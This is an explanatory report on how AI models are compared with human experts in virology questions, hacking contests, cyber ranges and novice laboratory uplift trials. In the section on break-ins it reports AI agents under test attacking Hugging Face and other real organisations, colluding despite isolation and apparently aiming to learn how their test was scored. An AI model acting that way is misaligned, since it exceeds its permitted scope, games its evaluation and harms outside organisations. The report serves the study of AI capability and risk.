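The example depends on the assumption that the model's errors are unrelated to the experts'. If the model struggled with the same questions as the experts, its score would fall along with theirs, and it might well still score lower. Real cases are probably somewhere in between. In the FrontierMath competition, o4-mini solved only problems that at least one human team had also solved, which suggests that people and models find many of the same problems hard.

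The choice of questions can also favour people. Some benchmarks contain questions that people wrote specifically to defeat existing models, and Declerck and colleagues cite one such test on which models scored far below humans. Epoch AI chose its competition problems partly to suit the participants' backgrounds and acknowledges that this gave them some advantage. But the competition had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the average team's score rose from 19% to about 30%. The same adjustment predicted that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, where it had actually scored 19%, so Epoch AI doubts that the adjustment works.

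### Whether the test measures the ability

A comparison can be fair in all these ways and still lack construct validity, and the review by Bean and colleagues suggests that this is common. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

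These counts involve judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it doesn't include the VCT.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from psychology. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. Justen's finding that models also did well on other biology benchmarks gives some support on the first check. The second is harder to pass because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. A rise in VCT scores could partly reflect better general reasoning rather than more knowledge of virology. That would weaken the claim that a model "knows virology", but its help with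 a failed experiment would be just as useful to a scientist.

### What a large lead survives

A flawed comparison can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it, so these flaws don't show that models are worse than their scores. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research showing that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. A model may also do badly because testers gave it poor instructions, no tools or only one attempt. McCaslin and colleagues note that better prompting and tools can raise a model's score as much as a large increase in its size would.

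A large lead can also hold despite some error in the comparison. If better pay and more time had raised the virologists' average by half, they would have scored about 33%, still well short of o3's 43.8%. A much smaller error could erase the systems' 3.4-point lead on BoolQ. When other testers find a similar lead with different experts and questions, a small sample or a lucky run is unlikely to explain it.

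Repeating a test doesn't help with a flaw that affects every run. In the invented example, the writers could recruit a thousand experts and run the model a hundred times, and the model would still come out far ahead on those 40 questions. To find the flaw, they would have to go back to the full 100 questions or have other people write questions without filtering them by the experts' mistakes. Similarly, if questions leak, a model trained on the answers will do well every time. Errors in the answer key will also cause the same correct answers to be counted as wrong in every run.

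A large lead doesn't make a comparison fair if the baseline is made up of the wrong people. Beating biologists who have never grown a virus shows little about how a model compares with virologists. Even a twofold lead over individuals may disappear against a team, as the rough calculation with three virologists suggested.

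## Who are the humans in the cyber comparisons?

In headlines about AI beating human hackers, the humans may be thousands of teams who signed up for a contest, users of a website that pays for bug reports, or ten professionals hired by researchers. Sometimes nobody competed, and the human figure is an estimate of how long the work would take a person. These baselines vary far more than the virology ones do.

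### Ranks in a contest

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), players break into prepared systems to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The training company Hack The Box opened two of its contests to AI agents in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the best agent finished in the top 5% of the first contest and the top 10% of the second.

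In the first contest, 403 teams registered and the best agent came 20th, which put it in the top 5%. But only 158 teams solved at least one of the 20 challenges, and among those the agent was in the top 13%. The other 245 teams may have tried and failed, or signed up and never attempted a challenge.

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger, with 8,129 registered human teams averaging a little over two players each. Of these teams, 3,994 solved at least one of the 62 challenges. The best agent solved 20 and came 859th. Petrov and Volkov conclude that it outperforms 90% of humans, but more than half of the teams it beat had solved nothing. Another agent solved only two challenges and came 3,199th. It outperformed 60% of human teams, but was in the bottom fifth of those that had solved anything.

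The choice of challenges also mattered. To make it easy for AI teams to take part, the organisers of the first contest used only cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles (working out what a program does without its source code) that an agent could solve on its own machine. They set the difficulty so that one of their own agents would solve about half, but four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19 of the 20. In Cyber Apocalypse, about two-thirds of the challenges required players to interact with other machines. The agent that had come 20th in the first contest, with 19 solved, solved fewer than a third of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges.

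Hack The Box calls the first contest's challenges "easy-tier", according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The same article calls the agents' opponents "403 human red teams", a term for professionals who attack a client's systems to test them, but Petrov and Volkov say the entrants ranged from casual players to professionals. Several of the best human teams kept pace with the agents, and when Petrov and Volkov asked how, players credited years of experience with the standard techniques.

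An AI's result is harder to inflate when the comparison includes only the strongest teams. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on 12 combinations of agent and model that attempted the challenges from a live contest while they were still new. The best combination scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the top ten human teams. It cost $96.32 to run. So by early 2026 an agent could match strong teams at this kind of contest. The researchers also found that some challenges were hard for people but easy for agents, while others were easy for people but hard for agents, so a contest with a different mix could have produced a different ranking.

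Even so, every CTF challenge has a solution, because somebody put the flag there. Knowing this makes a challenge easier than attacking a system that may have no exploitable weakness.

### First place on HackerOne

HackerOne is a website where companies invite outsiders to look for security flaws in their software, often for a reward called a bug bounty. In June 2025, XBOW, an AI tool from a company of the same name, reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW examined real software with flaws that nobody had planted, so this was closer to practical work than a CTF is.

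The leaderboard ranks people by reputation. In The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025), HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins explains that reputation depends on how many vulnerabilities someone has found and how important each one is. The time spent searching doesn't count, so a tool that checks many companies' software day and night can come first by finding many ordinary flaws, even if someone who spends a month on a single subtle flaw is the better hacker.

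The humans in this comparison are whoever was submitting reports at the time. Nobody gave them the same targets or hours as XBOW, and a brilliant hacker who had a full-time job elsewhere and submitted no reports wouldn't be on the list. First place shows that XBOW was very productive, which matters to both defenders and attackers, but it is weak evidence of whether XBOW could find a flaw that a skilled person would miss.

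XBOW says it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had so far fixed 130 and accepted another 303 as genuine, together about 41% of the total. XBOW describes the discoveries as fully automated, but its security staff reviewed each report before sending it, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* counts 285 vulnerabilities. In it, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, explains that ordinary software with fixed rules confirmed the findings, and he advises against trusting a language model that claims to have found a vulnerability. So the leaderboard compared individual hackers with a combination of a language model, checking software and a company's staff.

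Waisman (2025) reports in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had also reached first place on the global leaderboards by August 2025. He takes this as proof that AI can match human-level security research. He was writing on the blog of XBOW, the company that sells the tool.

### Ten professionals on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, the ARTEMIS study, is the best of these comparisons in one respect, because the people and the agents did the same job on the same live network. The researchers recruited through professional circles, asked applicants about their certificates and the flaws they had published, and selected ten. They paid each one $2,000 for at least ten hours' work. People and agents used the same type of computer, and the researchers ranked the agents on their first ten hours only.

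Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for the damage an attacker could do with it. The winner scored 111.4, ARTEMIS 95.2 and the next professional 90.0. ARTEMIS would still have come second on potential damage alone, but it would have come third on technical difficulty or on the number of valid findings, with 9 against 13 for each of the top two people. The winner had also studied the outside of the network before the official start.

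Press coverage treated the two versions of ARTEMIS as one. The version that came second used several companies' models and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the researchers' figure of $60 for a professional. The version that cost $18 an hour used only OpenAI's GPT-5. It outscored five of the ten professionals, one of them by 0.2 points. Desmarais's headline, with its figure of €15 an hour, is true of the cheaper version only if "human hackers" means half of the professionals tested.

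The software around the model made as much difference as the choice of model. GPT-5 outscored five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two when run in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and none when run in an older research agent called CyAgent. Two other agents refused the task as given, although they ran on the same models as the two versions of ARTEMIS. Someone could use results from this one study to either support or refute the claim that "GPT-5 beats professional hackers".

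ARTEMIS and the professionals also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that the professionals all missed because they gave up when their browsers wouldn't load its page. Together, the ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, so a client who could afford a team would have learned far more from them than from ARTEMIS.

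The researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to test statistically for a difference between people and agents. They also list as limits that a normal penetration test lasts one to two weeks, and that the university's IT staff knew about the study and let through suspicious activity they would otherwise have blocked. The staff's leniency helped both people and agents, so it may not have affected the ranking, but it meant that neither faced a defender who was trying to stop them.

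### Hours in place of opponents

Contests and hired professionals are expensive, and many recent claims use a cheaper comparison, the time a person would need for the task. Researchers assign each task a human completion time, check how often a model completes tasks of different lengths, and work out its "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time or 80% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that, with a fixed computing budget, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble AISI's.

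AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it timed experts on few of them. These six tasks largely determine the results for the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, completed all six on every attempt, so AISI could not use these tasks to find the model's limit.

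METR, a nonprofit that popularised time horizons, has the same difficulty with its software engineering and research tasks. The enlarged set it released in January 2026 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, and the other 26 times are estimates (METR, 2026). It had measured 6 of the 14 such tasks in the older set, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% just as models were becoming good enough for the long tasks to matter.

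METR publishes a wide margin of error with each horizon. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. METR calculates this range by repeatedly drawing new samples from its tasks and runs, which shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks. The range doesn't account for the possibility that the experts misjudged how long the tasks take humans.

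How much such a mistake matters depends on whether the horizon is used to measure a model's ability or the rate of progress. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, but the growth rate is still correct because all the horizons are off by the same factor. If only the long tasks have inflated times, recent models look better than they should while older ones don't, and progress appears faster than it was. This second error is the greater concern because most of the long tasks have only estimated times. Experts could also underestimate how long a big job takes, as people often do with their own work, which would make progress appear slower than it was.

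Measured times have problems too. For Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box timed each player from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. The contest lasted five days, so players must have spent some of that time sleeping or working on other challenges. Petrov and Volkov used these times to estimate that AI could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour, but that hour probably overstates the actual work.

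AISI estimated in February 2026 that the cyber horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Newer models are completing tasks that earlier ones failed, so the conclusion that models are improving quickly doesn't depend much on the human times, although a claim such as "AI can now do twelve hours of a hacker's work" does.

### Twenty hours on The Last Ones

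A cyber range is a simulated computer network for safely trying multi-step attacks. AISI built one called The Last Ones to test whether models could carry out a whole attack, since a CTF challenge usually tests one skill at a time. The range represents a company's network, and the attack has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into nine milestones, from scouting the network to stealing data from a protected internal database.

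In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the range. This is a judgement about the size of the job, not a result from a direct contest between humans and the model. The commentator Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, gives AISI's estimate as 14 hours. Neither figure shows what share of human experts would finish, or how many attempts they would need. If a competent professional would succeed nearly every time, the model's 3 successes in 10 attempts are much worse than human performance,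 even though it completed "20 hours of work".

A low success rate can still be dangerous because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On a real network, though, the first failure may alert defenders and make later attempts harder.

With only ten attempts per model, small differences between models mean little. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. That makes a real improvement more likely than the first range alone suggests.

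AISI states that The Last Ones had no one defending the network and no defensive software of the kind companies often use, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The model started with access to the network, whereas a real attacker must first get in. The designers had also deliberately built in a route to the target, as AISI later noted when describing a harder range.

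These omissions make the model's task easier, and they also shorten the human estimate. An intruder on a defended network might wait days between steps to avoid notice. The 20-hour estimate is for someone who doesn't have to avoid notice, so it doesn't show how long an expert would need to rob a real company.

AISI concluded from these results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

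### A harder range, and no human time

AISI responded by building a range with stronger security, which it described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). The designers didn't deliberately include a route through the network, so the models had to find one that AISI didn't know existed. This removes one of the main differences between a CTF and a real network.

| Range | Model | Published | Runs that reached the goal |
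|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

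Mathur reports the run counts for the two Astra models in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and adds that an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

This result includes no human comparison, but two numbers in the coverage could be mistaken for one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve a test that had taken five months to build. AISI's staff spent those five months making the range, which doesn't show how long an expert would take to break into it. The five-hour run must be one of the faster ones, because Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra was slower,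 with a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company's network in several ways. It had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. The models also ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse.

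A separate test suggests that the absence of a security team matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers an earlier test by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra scored 100% on small tasks in simulated network attacks but 52% on evasion tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%. Astra was better than Sol at breaking in but not noticeably better at avoiding detection. Irregular also found that Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the two organisations probably use different standards for the term.

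Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped to review the range's design. He warns that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he adds that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without help. He bases this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, not on a comparison with human hackers.

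### Break-ins at real organisations

By the time AISI tested Zero Energy, AI agents had broken into real organisations. These agents belonged to the companies that developed them.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) shows that the company traced the attack to its agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI says that Astra, which was still in development, was not involved.

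At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

These events are evidence that agents can break into real networks, which a ranking against human players can't show. An agent might beat every player at a CTF and still fail on a network that wasn't designed to be broken into. At Hugging Face and the other organisations, the agents succeeded on networks whose owners hadn't agreed to a test or relaxed their security for one. Whether a human would have been faster makes no difference to the organisations that were breached.

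Good scores on cyber tests carried over to real systems in at least four cases. In the Hugging Face case, the test and the real attack were part of the same run. Test networks do contain planted flaws and lack defenders, but these cases weaken the objection that the tests are only games whose scores may not carry over.

However, to work out a success rate from these four breaches, we would need to know how many other systems the agents tried and failed to enter, and how well each organisation had protected itself. The breaches show that agents can break into some real organisations, but the ranges are still better evidence of how often a given model succeeds under known conditions.

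Criminals and other attackers are using AI too. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. One may have been the late-November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits and state pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it "AI-enabled", partly because of its speed. But he didn't explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack alone, and Downing Street's own wording was more cautious (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Until investigators publish their findings, this case is weak evidence about what AI contributed.

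### What about people who can't hack?

The breaches are evidence about agents working without a person. In one way, this makes them more relevant to unskilled users than a virology score, because a hacking agent does the work itself, while somebody has to carry out a chatbot's laboratory advice by hand. In Zero Energy, AISI gave the models only an objective, which a person with no training could have typed.

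But the attack on Hugging Face used more than a thousand agents, running inside the company that had built them. An unskilled person normally has one account with a public version of a model, which the developer has trained to refuse to help with attacks and may be monitoring. AISI, in the passage that Mathur quotes, adds that an attacker would also have to get into the target network and then avoid its security team or finish before the team could stop them. Someone who doesn't know how to do these things would depend on the model for them, and Zero Energy tested neither. Help Net Security notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

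The closest evidence on actual users comes from the NCSC's account of recent attacks. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their AI tools gave them speed, persistence and low cost, but no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. This is consistent with people who could already hack now doing more of it. But some of the attackers could be beginners who used AI to reach an ordinary attacker's level. That would be a large gain for them, and their attacks would look the same from outside. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know who the attackers were and what they could do before, and the government hasn't named anyone in the pensions department case.

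One of the barriers may not last, because a developer can refuse requests or close an account only while the model runs on the developer's own computers. Haigh cites AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the best models. He expects open-weight models with hacking abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027.

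## Does a high-scoring model make a novice able to do the work?

In two studies from February 2026, novices attempted hard biology tasks with or without AI. AI helped a great deal in one study, which used mostly written questions. In the other, novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and those with AI completed the main tasks no more often than those without.

Both are uplift studies, which test only people, whereas a comparison with experts also tests the model. Some participants have the model and the internet, while a control group has only the internet. The control group is needed because a novice who succeeds with a chatbot might have succeeded with a search engine too.

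Ideally, researchers choose at random which volunteers get the model. If volunteers could choose for themselves, the keenest might all pick the model, and they would probably have done better even without it.

### Ten novices and sixty questions

Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people for the written questions, most of them with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered 60 of the VCT's 322 questions. Each question went to two people, who had up to 90 minutes to answer it. Each person alternated between working with AI and without it. With AI, they could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the answers.

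These ten novices switched conditions in a fixed order, so their study was not quite a randomised trial, although *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes both February studies that way. Still, each novice worked under both conditions, so a difference in ability between two groups can't explain the result.

The novices got 27.7% of the VCT questions right with AI and 5.1% without it. If the answers were split evenly between the two conditions, that is about 17 of 60 right with AI and 3 of 60 without. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a large gap.

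The novices with AI also scored above the virologists' 22%, but this lead is much less certain. With 60 answers, the margin of error on the novices' score runs from roughly 18% to 40%, and the true range is wider because the same few people gave all the answers. The novices also had three to six times as long per question, and virologists given the same 90 minutes might well have done better.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets of tasks in the study. This figure is a ratio of odds (right answers per wrong answer), which makes the gain look a little larger than it was. Accuracy increased by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%.

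AI didn't help on every task. On a long virology design exercise, people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the published paper behind the exercise, and they suspect that not having to find it removed much of the benefit of having a model. If they are right, some of the benefit on other tasks came from models finding information faster than a search engine could. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes the result hard to interpret.

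In the study, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safety measures. Zhang and colleagues inferred this from what participants wrote about their work, so someone who met a refusal but didn't mention any difficulty would count among the 90%.

### Worse than the models they were using

On most of the tests, the novices would have done better to copy a good model's answers.

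| Test | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22% | 43.8% (o3, full test) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average of several models) |

A novice who copied o3's answer to every VCT question would probably have scored around 44%. The ten novices had access to o3 but scored 28%. Some may have relied on weaker models, which would explain part of the gap. They may also have changed correct answers.

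The VCT gives no partial credit, so one such change can lose the whole question. Suppose a model correctly judges all six statements in a question, and a novice has a 7% chance of overruling it on each one. The novice's answer will then be fully correct only about 65% of the time. At that rate, a novice who never corrected the model's mistakes would reduce a score of 43.8% to about 28%. Real novices will have corrected some mistakes, so they must also have overruled correct judgments more often than this, or used the model less well in other ways.

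Zhang and colleagues found that about 83% of the participants with AI tried to verify what a model told them, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. When participants with AI said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

This suggests that they often couldn't tell good advice from bad. Checking an answer helps only if the person can recognise a mistake. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, argues in the Hindustan Times that someone who needs a model's help won't know when the help is bad.

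The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from the test online. The researchers stopped collecting data on it early to limit the effect, but the result is still only weak evidence that people add something to the models.

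Scale AI, whose research division led the study, concludes that the risk depends heavily on how people use a model, not just on the model's capability.

### When people have to describe the problem themselves

An uplift study can also find that AI makes people do worse. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and decided what was wrong and what to do. Some participants used a language model, and a control group used other sources, such as a web search.

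According to InfoCom's *Τα γλωσσικά μοντέλα αποτυγχάνουν να βοηθήσουν τους ασθενείς στη λήψη ιατρικών αποφάσεων* (2026), the models alone identified a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people using the models.

According to the University of Oxford, participants often didn't know which details the model needed, and its answers mixed good recommendations with bad ones. Small changes in wording also affected the advice. InfoCom reports that when two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model advised one to seek emergency help and the other to lie down.

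AI helped the novices who took the VCT a lot, probably in part because they could give the model an expert's question unchanged. People in the Oxford trial had to decide for themselves what to tell the model. That trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, so its figures may not hold for current models. But users still have to tell a better model what is wrong.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

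*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people recruited around Boston to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76). No participant had more than two weeks of experience with the main laboratory techniques. But most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences or related fields, so they knew more biology than the average person.

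The participants worked on five tasks that stand in for stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers used only harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so the participants could not combine their work into a dangerous virus.

Between June and August 2025, participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a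 group. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

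That measure was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

AI may have helped with some tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates falls just short of statistical significance. It becomes significant if the analysis includes only people who attended nearly every session, but excluding the others could introduce differences between the groups that random assignment is meant to prevent. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which raises the chance of a false positive.

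### Four people against five

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Four successes against five is far from significant, so several newspapers and commentators could fairly report "no significant difference". This doesn't mean that AI had no effect, because a trial can miss a real effect when too few people succeed in either group.

So few participants finished that the trial was seriously limited in its ability to detect a difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% and 27%. Only about 6% of participants finished. With five finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant.

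The researchers calculated afterwards how often a trial like theirs would detect a real effect. It would have a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

People with AI finished 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

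To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one in the simpler analysis by coincidence.) If 20 in 100 novices would complete a task with only the internet, an estimated 28 would do so with AI (95% interval 15 to 52).

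By this estimate, there is about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. That falls short of the usual standard of proof, but it isn't evidence that AI makes no difference. The estimate's upper limit also makes a fivefold or tenfold gain from the models of mid-2025 very unlikely. The analysis was "post hoc", meaning it wasn't part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

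The AI group also got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that isn't statistically significant. A person who gets far into a task counts at every step on the way, so the 21 steps aren't separate pieces of evidence. The AI group was behind only at the last step in joining DNA, where a person either had the right product or didn't.

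Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the success of any novices at all should not be dismissed. He has a point, although five of the nine who finished had no AI. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the stages into one project, so even the nine who finished didn't show that they could make a virus from scratch on their own.

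### Do test scores overstate practical help?

The trial may mean that a high score on a test such as the VCT is a poor guide to whether a model can help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on the VCT and similar benchmarks, yet the models produced no clear gain on the main measure. They point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, how to judge the answer or what to ask next.

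The participants' own experience supports this reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how something should look and how to hold it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Joe Torres, another senior author, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

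In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors writes that the result surprised most specialists and superforecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the result and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, so they didn't treat uplift in a laboratory as equivalent to an increase in attacks.

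### Or did the trial understate it?

Alternatively, the trial may have been a poor test of what AI could do for a more capable or determined person. The post for METR argues that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that people may be slow to learn to use a model well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

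Participants were also not allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions. Someone who badly wanted to succeed would read in the evenings, practise for longer than eight weeks and perhaps find a partner. These things would help a person without AI too, so they wouldn't necessarily increase the uplift. But a task so hard that almost everyone fails can't show much benefit from better advice, and the extra preparation might get more people to the point where good advice determines whether they finish.

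Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users. This seems to count against the idea that people just needed to use it more, but only weakly, because people who are stuck probably ask more questions, and their difficulties could hide a benefit from the answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that skill in using the models may matter more than the amount of use, and that four hours of training may have been too little.

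Benchmarks may overstate what an untrained novice gains from a model, and the trial may also understate what a practised user could gain. Hong and colleagues accept that both may be true and say their trial can't separate the two effects. They also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) gives reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. Many people took the trial as proof that it is, because the models had the answers but the novices lacked the skill to carry them out. For the paper, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and the think tank RAND went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

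The study looked closely at the task of joining DNA. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. These choices depend on reading and reasoning, where a language model ought to be most useful.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group had used both the right materials and a workable method in their final attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 people who requested the right materials. Only 12 of those 56 made the right product, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the manual work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and some then used those.

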